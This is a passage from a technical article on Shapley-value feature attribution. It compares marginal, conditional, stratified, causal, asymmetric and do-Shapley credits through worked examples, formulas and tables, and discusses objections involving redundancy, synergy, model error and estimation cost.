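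In the two-bit example, the only plausible inputs are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Once ManifoldShap discards the others, knowing either bit determines the other, and each bit gets a credit of 0.25 for all three models. These are the conditional credits, so the repair loses the model dummy property, one of the main reasons for choosing marginal removal.

The result can also depend on the threshold the analyst sets for counting a combination of features as plausible. In the loan example, 10% of applicants have only a job and 10% have only a home. If the analyst counts these combinations as plausible, the job gets 30 points and the home gets 10, as under marginal removal. If a stricter threshold excludes them, each gets 20. The analyst also has to estimate the plausible region from data, which introduces another source of error.

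An earlier fix, from the 2022 paper *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that implausible inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that the credits then explain the product rather than the model. Their example has two independent normal features and the model $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$, which ignores $x_2$. In the product, the density cancels the dependence on $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets no credit.

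Miroshnikov and colleagues instead treat each group of dependent features as a single player. If the groups are independent of each other, a group gets the same credit under marginal and conditional removal. In the two-bit example, the pair gets 0.5 under both rules for all three models. The analyst no longer has to choose a rule or a plausible region, but can't tell which bit the model uses.

### Comparing records only within groups

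Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, also defends marginal removal and accepts that extrapolation is a problem. His example has a normally distributed feature $X_1$ and a feature $X_2$ that is 1 when $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is a line in $X_1$ that changes slope at zero. If the slope is 1 for negative values and 3 for positive ones, one formula for the output is $f = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$.

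Several programs can produce this bent line. One applies the formula even when $x_2$ doesn't match the sign of $x_1$. Another is a decision tree that branches on $x_2$ first and then only on $x_1$, so it returns a constant for mismatched inputs. A third is a tree that ignores $x_2$. If the trees have enough branches, all three programs return nearly the same outputs for real records, but their marginal credits for the record $(-2, 0)$ are very different.

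| Program | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | −3.40 | 0.60 |
| Tree that branches on $x_2$ first | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| Tree that ignores $x_2$ | −2.80 | 0 |

Even the sign of $x_2$'s credit depends on how the program extrapolates. Rozenfeld adds that if the data contain some noise, which of the trees the learning algorithm builds may depend on chance.

Rozenfeld's fix, the stratified approach, compares a record only with others that have the same value of $x_2$. The output for this record is −2, and the average among records with $x_2 = 0$ is −0.80, so $x_1$ gets a credit of −1.20. This avoids impossible inputs, but the average over all records is 0.80, so he still has to assign the −1.60 difference between the two averages. He assigns it by causal direction. If $X_1$ determines $X_2$, then $x_1$ gets all of it, and the credits are −2.80 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.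 If $X_2$ determines the sign of $X_1$, then $x_2$ gets it, and the credits are −1.20 and −1.60.

The price is causal knowledge about the features, which marginal removal doesn't require. The stratified credits also violate Shapley's symmetry axiom, as Rozenfeld acknowledges.

He applied the method to about 680,000 French car insurance policies, using a model that predicts how often drivers make claims. Two of its inputs are the driver's age and the bonus-malus score, which starts at 100 and falls as drivers go without claims. Drivers aged 18 to 23 rarely have scores near 50, but most drivers over 35 do, so marginal removal creates many inputs that pair a young driver with a score near 50. Comparing drivers only with others of the same age changed the credits for the score considerably, raising them for older drivers and lowering them for younger ones. The credits for most other features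 barely changed. The choice of comparison group therefore matters on real data, but nobody knows the correct credits here, so this result can't show that the stratified ones are better.

### What credit implies about changing a feature

People often use Shapley values to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected applicant may want to know which feature to improve, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values can be useless for such predictions, even if every input is realistic.

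For example, suppose a model has one feature, which takes the values 1 to 5 equally often. The record to explain has the value 3.

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In both models, the output is 3 and the average is 2, so the feature gets a credit of 1. But raising the feature from 3 to 4 increases the output of model A and reduces the output of model B. The credit compares the output with an average over the whole population, so it doesn't determine how the output changes near the record.

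The main theorem extends this to many features. It covers every method with two properties. The credits must add up to the difference between the output and its average. And if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's credit must depend only on its own function. Marginal Shapley values have both. Now choose a record, a feature, and two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in that feature, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the credits has to decide which of the two describes the model. Let $p$ be the probability of recognizing a rising model and $q$ the probability of recognizing a falling one, each for the hardest model of its kind. Then

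$$p + q \le 1.$$

A coin toss already achieves $p + q = 1$, so the credits provide no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The proof uses the same method as the table. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behavior near the record, then adjust it farther away until the credit takes whatever value they want. This requires that some of the data lie outside the small interval around the record, and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the credits do show the effect of a change.

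A positive credit therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and zero credit doesn't imply that changing it would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' results.

The theorem is about the worst case, so typical models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the credits predicted the model's response. For almost all datasets and tasks, SHAP was close to random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the record, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

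These results don't favor conditional removal. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for marginal removal and leave the conditional version to future work, but the two rules agree when features are independent, so conditional removal also fails in that case. Restricting interventions to plausible inputs doesn't help either, since every input in the table above is real.

They recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and an analyst wants to detect whether a change of up to 5% in the feature can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, $n$ runs at random values detect such an effect with probability $1 - 0.6^n$, so five runs give a 92% chance. For ten features that change together, the analyst needs about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. Rerunning the model also intervenes on its inputs, but it measures the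 effect of a particular change directly instead of inferring it from a Shapley average.

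## Objections to the information reading: redundancy, estimation and model error

The objection about off-distribution inputs doesn't apply to conditional removal, but other objections do. The first is that the Shapley average can give the same credit to features that carry information in opposite ways.

### Redundancy and synergy

Suppose $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the copied-bit case, $X_1$ and $X_2$ always equal $Y$, so either feature alone determines it. In the exclusive-or case, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coin tosses, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either toss alone leaves $Y$ as uncertain as before, but the two together determine it.

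| Information about $Y$, in bits | Copied bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 0 |
| $X_2$ alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to $X_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credit to $X_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A copied bit adds 1 bit if we learn it first and 0 if we learn it second, while for exclusive-or these amounts are 0 and 1. The average is 1/2 bit in both cases, but if the features are sensor readings, losing one sensor does no harm in the copied-bit case and makes the other useless in the exclusive-or case. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives a similar calculation for two identical AI models, each of which gets credit of 1/2 although the other could replace it.

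Partial information decomposition is an attempt to separate such cases. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide what two features reveal about $Y$ into four parts. Each feature has some unique information ($\mathrm{Unq}_1$ and $\mathrm{Unq}_2$), which the other lacks. Redundancy ($\mathrm{Red}$) is information that either feature provides, and synergy ($\mathrm{Syn}$) is information that only the two together provide. The parts must satisfy

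$$
\begin{aligned}
I(Y; X_1) &= \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Red}, \\
I(Y; X_2) &= \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Red}, \\
I(Y; X_1, X_2) &= \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Syn}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Putting these into Shapley's formula for two players gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(\mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Red}) + \tfrac12(\mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Syn}) = \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \tfrac12\mathrm{Red} + \tfrac12\mathrm{Syn}.$$

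A feature's Shapley credit is its unique information plus half the redundancy and half the synergy. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) has the same formula for economic inequality. The information is all redundancy for the copied bit and all synergy for exclusive-or, so each feature's credit is half a bit in both cases.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so mutual information determines the difference between synergy and redundancy, but neither amount by itself. In the AND example the difference is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. Finding the separate amounts requires a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define it as the smallest amount of information that any one feature provides about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. By this definition the AND example has 0.311 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique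 information. But $A$ and $B$ are independent tosses, so one could also argue that they share no information. The redundancy is then 0, each feature has 0.311 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.189 bits. Each feature's Shapley credit is 0.406 bits under both definitions.

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus about which is best. Williams and Beer's own definition awkwardly assigns one bit of redundancy to two independent tosses when $Y$ is simply the pair of them. The identity axiom, proposed as a remedy, requires the redundancy in such a case to equal the mutual information between the features, which is 0 here. However, *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition can satisfy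 both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms unless some of its parts are negative.

The proof uses three bits, each the exclusive-or of the other two, and an outcome that consists of all three. Each bit is redundant in the sense that we can learn it either directly or from the other two. No two of the bits share any information, so the three redundancies are separate and add up to three bits. But the outcome contains only two bits of information.

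Defenders of the information reading can reply that averaging hides the difference, and that an analyst can report the amounts being averaged. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, do this by adapting a regression method from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024). They consider the gain from adding a feature to each possible set of other features. The feature's unique part is the smallest gain. Its redundant part is the gain it brings alone minus the smallest gain, and its synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain it brings alone. Aghilar and colleagues use marginal removal, but the definitions work for any value function. If value is measured in bits, a feature has only redundancy in the copied-bit case and only synergy in the exclusive-or case, one bit in each.

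They also show that a common alternative, giving each pair of features a positive or negative interaction score, can fail. For the exclusive-or of three bits, some standard scores are zero for every pair, which hides the synergy. Other scores are 1/4 or −1/4, although no pair carries any information without the third bit.

Reporting the gains isn't a complete solution, because different situations can have the same value function. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each contain one bit common to both and one independent coin toss. The outcome consists of the common bit and the exclusive-or of the two tosses, so there is one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Each feature alone provides 1 bit, and together they provide 2 bits. These values are the same when the outcome is a pair of independent tosses, one in each feature, so no formula based only on them can distinguish the two situations.

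Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, solve this by changing the game. Their players are sets of features, so the pair $\{X_1, X_2\}$ can get credit of its own. It gets credit only if all three variables are related in a way that their pairwise relationships don't imply. The pair gets the whole bit for exclusive-or and nothing for the copied bit. In the mixed example, it gets 1 bit and each feature gets 1/2 bit. For the pair of tosses, each feature gets 1 bit and the feature pair gets nothing. The method avoids the impossibility theorem because it doesn't measure redundancy. It also needs a credit for every set of features, which means about a million credits for 20 features.

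### Adding a copy of a feature

As in the BMI example, conditional credits depend on which features the analyst lists, and even an exact copy of a listed feature changes them. Suppose we add a feature $C$ to the AND example that always equals $B$. It reveals nothing new, but it changes the orders in which we can learn the features. Kumar and colleagues work out the effect for any value function. If $\Delta(i, S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is what feature $i$ adds to the set $S$, the credits are

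$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_A &= \tfrac13\Delta(A, \emptyset) + \tfrac23\Delta(A, \{B\}), \\
\phi_B = \phi_C &= \tfrac13\Delta(B, \emptyset) + \tfrac16\Delta(B, \{A\}).
\end{aligned}
$$

$A$ comes first in a third of the orders, and in the rest $B$ or its copy $C$ comes before it. $B$ adds something only if it comes before $C$. It does so by coming first in a third of the orders and by coming second, after $A$, in a sixth. Without the copy, each of these fractions would be 1/2.

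| Credit in bits | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.406 | 0.437 |
| $B$ | 0.406 | 0.187 |
| $C$ | not listed | 0.187 |

$A$ gains credit because it adds more information after $B$ (0.5 bits) than before it (0.311 bits), and it now comes after $B$ or its copy more often. When features overlap, copying one lowers the other's credit instead. In the loan example, job and home get conditional credits of 24 and 16 points. If the bank records home ownership in two fields, the job's credit falls to 20 and each home field gets 10, so together the home fields make home ownership look as important as the job.

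This matters for audits. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature $B$ and an innocuous feature $C$ that matches it perfectly. An auditor who lists both features will report a different credit for $B$ from one who lists only $B$, although the model gives each person the same output in both cases. Marginal removal doesn't have this problem if the model ignores $C$.

The simplest reply is to treat $B$ and $C$ as a single player, which restores 0.406 for $A$ and gives the other 0.406 to the pair. This works well for exact copies, but real tables more often contain near copies, such as two blood pressure readings from the same visit, and the analyst has to decide how similar two features must be to count as one.

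Kumar and colleagues also discuss a causal reply by Frye and colleagues, who propose counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If $B$ causes its copy $C$, then $C$ always comes after $B$ and gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues write that the other credits then stay as they were without the copy, but this isn't generally true. In the AND example, three orders remain, and $A$ comes first in only one. With equal weights, $A$ still gets 0.437 bits and $B$ gets 0.374. To return both to 0.406, the analyst would have to weight the orders so that $A$ comes before $B$ half the time.

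### Choosing features by their credit

People often use Shapley values to decide which features to keep. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) gives examples, solved exactly, in which this goes wrong. In one, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent normal features with equal variance, and the outcome is their sum plus noise. A fourth feature, $D$, is the same sum plus its own noise. The value of a set of features is the $R^2$ of a linear regression on them.

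| Feature | Credit | $R^2$ if we drop it |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.255 | 0.75 |
| $A$, $B$ or $C$ | 0.165 each | 0.625 |

The $R^2$ with all four features is 0.75, and dropping $D$ does not lower it, even though $D$ has the highest credit. This credit comes from the orders in which $D$ is added early, since $D$ alone explains 56% of the variance, while each of the others alone explains 25%. An analyst who keeps the three features with the highest credits will keep $D$ and two of the others and get an $R^2$ of 0.625, whereas keeping the three features other than $D$ would give 0.75.

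A redundant feature can even get more credit than all the necessary features combined. In Ma and Tourani's other example, the outcome is likely if two yes-or-no features agree and unlikely if they differ. Knowing both features predicts the outcome with 90% accuracy, but knowing only one gives 52.5%, barely better than chance. A third feature is a four-valued code that predicts each of the other two with 95% accuracy. The code alone gives about 82% accuracy for the outcome. It adds nothing once both other features are known, yet it gets 21.9 percentage points of credit, while they get 9.0 each.

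These results show that the average information a feature provides over all orders is the wrong quantity for choosing features. They don't refute the information reading, which describes that average. Whether to drop a feature depends on how much information it adds once all the others are known. For two features, this is $I(Y; X_1 \mid X_2) = \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Syn}$, which excludes the redundancy. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) uses partial information decomposition to argue for conditional mutual information of this kind.

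In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) score each feature by its minimum contribution across the feature orders in Shapley's formula, instead of its average. Their example is a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome, with noise at each step. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two features don't help predict the outcome. The Shapley credits for explained variance are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so these two redundant features get more than a third of the total. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly single out $X_3$.

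The minimum can also miss informative features. It works if a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. Exclusive-or violates this condition because each toss adds no information alone but all of it once the other is known, so both tosses get a minimum of zero. Both copies of a copied bit also get zero, since each is redundant given the other. Dropping every feature with a minimum of zero would lose all the information in both cases. Dropping one feature at a time and recalculating helps in the copied-bit case.

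### When the model is wrong

The correspondence between $v(S)$ and mutual information requires an optimal model. For any other model, let $q(Y \mid x_S)$ be the prediction that conditional removal produces from the features in $S$. If $v(S)$ is minus the average loss, then

$$v(S) = -H(Y \mid X_S) - E\big[D\big(p(Y \mid X_S) \,\|\, q(Y \mid X_S)\big)\big].$$

The last term is the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. It changes with $S$, so the credits reflect both information and the model's mistakes.

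Suppose an outcome is a fair coin toss and a model's only feature is independent of it. The model still predicts heads with 90% probability when the feature is 1 and 10% when it is 0. Both values are equally common, so without the feature the prediction is 50% and the loss is 1 bit. With the feature, the loss rises to 1.737 bits. The feature gets a credit of −0.737 bits, although its mutual information with the outcome is zero.

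A model's credits can also miss information that a feature carries about the outcome. In the AND example, if a model makes the best possible predictions from $A$ alone, $A$ gets a credit of 0.311 bits and $B$ gets 0, even though $B$ is just as informative about the outcome.

The information reading still holds for the model's own output, that is, for an outcome $Z$ drawn with the model's predicted probabilities. In the coin example, the feature carries 0.531 bits about $Z$, which is correct even though the model is useless. In the AND example, $B$ carries no information about $Z$, which is also correct. For numerical outputs, Gnasso similarly measures how well the known features predict the model's output, so the credits divide the variance of the output and remain meaningful even if the model is bad.

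This reply is sound, but it gives up part of the appeal of the information reading. A doctor who wants to know which symptoms reveal a disease can't learn this from information about an inaccurate model's output. She could have a new model trained for each set of features, as in Ma and Tourani's examples, but the new models would have to be nearly optimal. Zheng and Raskutti prove that a set of features predicts as well as the full list exactly when the remaining features add no further information about the outcome. Their proof assumes that the best possible predictor is among the models considered.

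### Estimating the conditional distributions

Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional removal can require up to $2^d$ different conditional distributions for $d$ features. With 14 features there are 16,384 sets of known features, and with 30 there are more than a billion. When features are continuous, usually no other record shares the known values exactly, so the analyst has to model how the features depend on each other. Errors in this additional model affect the explanation.

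For some models, conditional Shapley values are harder to compute exactly than marginal ones. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that marginal Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and ensembles of regression trees, whether the distribution is a finite dataset or a hidden Markov model, a flexible family of distributions with dependent features. Conditional Shapley values for the same models are NP-hard on finite datasets, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them unless P = NP. For neural networks and ensembles of classification trees, marginal values are hard to compute as well. These results concern exact computation in the worst case, so good approximations may still be possible.

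Approximations come in two main types. One learns the distribution of the absent features and samples from it. The other trains a regression to predict $f(x)$ from the known features alone, which works because the conditional average is the best guess at the model's output. Regressions tend to be most accurate when analysts train a separate one for each set of known features, but training thousands of large models takes too long.

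Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a new table as part of its input and makes predictions in a single pass. For each set of known features, Olsen and Christensen give it those columns and the outputs of the model they want to explain.

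The first test used simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which the correct conditional credits could be calculated. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods. Methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data did better still, but became much worse when the data followed a different distribution.

On real data the correct credits are unknown, so Olsen and Christensen measured how well each estimate of $v(S)$ predicted the full output. This is a fair way to compare estimators of the conditional average, but not removal rules. TabPFN had the lowest error on three of the five datasets. On one of these, an abalone dataset with eight features, its error was 3.3% lower than the previous best method's, and it ran in 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours. Part of the speedup came from running TabPFN on a graphics card, while the older method ran on an ordinary processor.

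The models explained in the other two datasets were based on decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. TabPFN was slightly less accurate there than regressions that also used trees. On the larger of these datasets, which had 14 features, TabPFN took three days, compared with 35 for a tree-based method. The number of feature sets still doubles with each additional feature, so even with faster predictions the computation takes too long when there are many features.

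A point estimate also doesn't show how much the credit might change with a different sample. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for conditional importance across a dataset. His method samples the absent features from a fitted model of their dependence, but the randomness of the draws makes the squared prediction error too large on average. He therefore splits the draws into two halves, calculates the average output $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$ from each, and replaces the squared error with the product

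$$\big(f(x) - \hat v_a\big)\big(f(x) - \hat v_b\big).$$

The halves are independent, so their random errors cancel on average.

In simulations with 500 records and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. But when two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for that pair contained the true values only 73% and 68% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the method still underestimates how much the estimates vary, even as they become accurate. When the fitted model had the wrong form of dependence, the intervals for the affected features contained the true values only 80% and 88% of the time.

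This weakness matters because strongly correlated features are the main reason to care about the choice of removal rule. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance value for the whole group of correlated features, or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

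## Interventions on the features in the world

Both removal rules use only the model and the data, so neither depends on why the features are correlated. The reason matters once someone asks what would happen if a feature changed. In the loan example, "What if she had a steady job?" can mean three things:

1. A clerk enters "steady job" on the form of an applicant who has none. What score does the model give?
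2. The applicant finds a steady job, other parts of her life change as a result, and the bank scores her again. What is her new score?
3. The applicant finds a steady job and takes out the loan. Does she repay it?

Each question has its own value function. As before, $\tilde X$ are the applicant's true features and $f$ is the model. $Y$ is now the real outcome, such as repayment.

| Question | What someone sets | What can respond | $v(S)$ |
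|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs of the model | The output | $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ |
| 2 | Real features | Other real features and the output | $E[f(\tilde X) \mid do(\tilde X_S = x_S)]$ |
| 3 | Real features | Other real features and the real outcome | $E[Y \mid do(\tilde X_S = x_S)]$ |

The first row is marginal removal. The second is causal-graph removal, and written out it is

$$v(S) = \sum_z P\big(\tilde X_{\bar S} = z \mid do(\tilde X_S = x_S)\big)\, f(x_S, z).$$

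An intervention affects only what the intervened features cause. If no feature causes another, the absent features keep their ordinary distribution $p(z)$, and the formula becomes that of marginal removal. If the known features all come before the absent ones in the causal order, and no hidden factor influences both, the absent features have the same distribution whether the known ones are set or observed. That distribution is $p(z \mid x_S)$, as in conditional removal.

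In the loan example, 80% of people with steady jobs own homes, compared with 50% of all applicants. Three causal structures could produce these figures, and each leads to a different explanation for the applicant.

| Why jobs and homes go together | $v$ with only the job set | $v$ with only the home set | Credit to the job | Credit to the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job enables people to buy a home | 86 | 60 | 33 | 7 |
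| Owning a home helps people find a job | 80 | 78 | 21 | 19 |
| Rich parents help with both | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Only the last row matches marginal removal. No row matches the conditional credits of 24 and 16, which would require job and home each to affect the other. The first two rows match the credits from SHAP's 2018 tree walk for trees that branch first on the job and first on the home, respectively. In effect, the walk treats the order of the branches as a causal order, although the learning algorithm chose that order to predict well.

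### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues call the credits for the second question causal Shapley values. They also split each credit into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose someone has already set the features in $U$ and now sets feature $i$. Let $m$ be the average output when feature $i$ has its new value but the features still absent keep the distribution they had before. Then

$$v(U \cup \{i\}) - v(U) = \underbrace{\big[m - v(U)\big]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\big[v(U \cup \{i\}) - m\big]}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

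In the first causal story, jobs enable people to buy homes. If someone sets the job first, the score rises from 50 to 80 because of the job itself, and from 80 to 86 because more people then own homes. If someone sets the home first, the job adds 30 points directly and nothing indirectly, since the home is already fixed. Averaged over the two orders, the job's credit is 33 points, of which 30 are direct and 3 are indirect. Under marginal removal, the indirect part is always zero.

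The correlated pair shows how much the credits can change. The model returns $A$ and ignores $B$, the correlation is 0.8, and both features equal 1. Each cell lists the credit for $A$, then for $B$. The last column shows asymmetric Shapley values, discussed later, which favor causes over their effects.

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
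| $B$ causes $A$ | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| $A$ causes $B$ | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A third factor causes both | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Each influences the other | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

If $B$ causes $A$, setting $B$ to 1 raises the expected value of $A$ to 0.8, and $B$ gets credit for this although the model doesn't use it. If $A$ causes $B$, or something else causes both, setting $B$ doesn't change $A$, and $B$ gets zero. Causal Shapley values therefore match neither position in the dispute over ignored features. On this view, such a feature deserves credit if it influences a feature that the model uses, but not if it is only a proxy for one.

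Few analysts know the complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues instead ask them to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group, the analyst must also say where the remaining correlations inside it come from. If they come from a hidden common cause, setting one feature does not change the others in the group. If the features influence each other, setting one has the same effect on the others as observing it.

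Heskes and colleagues applied this to a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They placed the long-term trend first in the causal order, then the season, then four weather variables. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. The marginal credits were nearly the same for both days and went mostly to the temperature. The causal credits differed because 13°C is cool for October and mild for December, and part of the credit went to the season. Heskes and colleagues find this closer to how people explain events, but they leave it to user studies to confirm.

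### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge in a different place. They keep conditional removal and change how much each order of arrival counts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\big[v(B_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^\pi)\big].$$

Here $B_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Shapley's formula gives every order the same weight. Frye and colleagues give equal weight to the orders in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the rest. An analyst can do this knowing only part of the causal order, such as that age comes before education.

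The credits still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry, which Frye and colleagues deliberately drop. If one feature completely determines another, the two are equally informative and symmetry requires them to share the credit. Someone who knows which feature is the cause may want to give that feature all the credit. In the loan example with the job first, the job gets 36 points and the home gets 4. In the correlated pair with $B$ first, $B$ gets 0.8 for the value of $A$ we would expect given $B$, and $A$ gets 0.2 for exceeding that value.

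Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex received fairly little credit under ordinary conditional removal but the largest asymmetric credit, roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and when it is placed before them, it gets credit for the information it shares with them.

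The same effect makes asymmetric values attractive in medicine. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) studies 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Dropping gene data from a prediction model for such patients often reduces its accuracy only slightly, because the stage of the disease already reflects much of what the genes do. The genes can still be important if they influence the stage. Asymmetric values that count only the orders in which genes come before stage give the genes credit for what they contribute through it. In a small simulation, this clearly increased the importance assigned to the genes.

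An auditor can also reverse the order. Suppose a college considers it fair that admission depends on the department an applicant chooses, even if women and men choose differently. Frye and colleagues put the department first and gender last, so that gender gets credit only for what the department doesn't explain. At the redlining bank from earlier, which approves only people from the north of the city, the refused applicant's ethnic group gets −0.3 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after the district. The auditor still has to decide whether the district is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan.

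Because asymmetric values rely on conditional removal, a feature that comes first gets credit for all its associations with later features, including those due to a hidden common cause. Asymmetric values can also be unstable. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that computes the exclusive-or of two independent bits. If the output is 1, each bit gets 1/4. If the analyst then declares that the first bit precedes the second, even though neither influences the other, the credits jump to 0 and 1/2, because the first bit is now always added first, when it adds nothing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, make the same objection more generally, arguing that a cause gets no credit for how it works together with its effects.

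Sun and colleagues also object to the symmetric causal values. Suppose the second feature is the sum of the first and an independent part, and the record is (0.2, 0.8), so 0.2 of the 0.8 came from the first feature. Intervening to set the second feature to 0.8 while the first is still unknown credits the second with all 0.8, including the 0.2 it inherited. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the causal graph as the players, so an intervention changes only what one feature passes along one arrow. This separates what a feature inherits from what it adds, but the analyst needs to know the arrows between individual features rather than just a rough ordering.

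### Explaining the real outcome

For the third question there is no program to rerun. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, describe a video streaming company that wants to know how discounts, bugs, sales calls and other factors contribute to keeping its customers. It can feed any record it likes to a model, but it can't rerun its customers with fewer bugs. They define do-Shapley values as

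$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Big(E\big[Y \mid do(x_{S \cup \{i\}})\big] - E\big[Y \mid do(x_S)\big]\Big).$$

The weights are Shapley's, written differently. If $Y$ is the output of a model, the formula gives causal Shapley values.

Jung and colleagues prove that no other credits satisfy four requirements:

- The credits add up to the expected outcome when someone sets all the features, measured from the average outcome.
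- A feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever else someone sets.
- Two features whose interventions always have the same effect get the same credit.
- The summed credits of any set of features approximate the effect of setting that set, in the sense of a weighted least-squares fit.

Unlike Shapley's theorem, this theorem doesn't start from a given value function, so it can single out a removal rule. It does so because its requirements already refer to interventions on real features. Only someone who asks the third question has reason to accept those requirements.

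Do-Shapley values explain an average outcome, even when they are computed for one person. If people with her characteristics would earn $40,000 on average and she earns $45,000, the values account for the difference between $40,000 and the overall average. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) assigns the other $5,000 to a noise term, and shows that this is correct if the noise simply adds to the outcome and no hidden factor affects both the outcome and the features.

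These values are hard to estimate from ordinary records, which show what happened but not what would have happened under an intervention. The first method required a separate formula, with its own trained models, for each set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model with the given graph and use it to simulate every intervention. They tested this on artificial data for which they could compute the correct credits. Flexible causal models produced credits close to the correct ones, and a linear model did much worse. Marginal credits were far off, as expected, because they measure a different quantity.

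Some interventions are redundant. If $A$ affects $Y$ only through $B$, then setting both has the same effect as setting $B$ alone. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) group the sets of features whose interventions must give the same value, and compute that value once per group. Depending on the graph, the number of groups ranges from about $n$, the number of features, to $2^n$. No intervention is redundant if every feature affects the outcome directly, as is usual when the outcome is a model's output and all the features are its inputs.

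### Breakfast and diabetes

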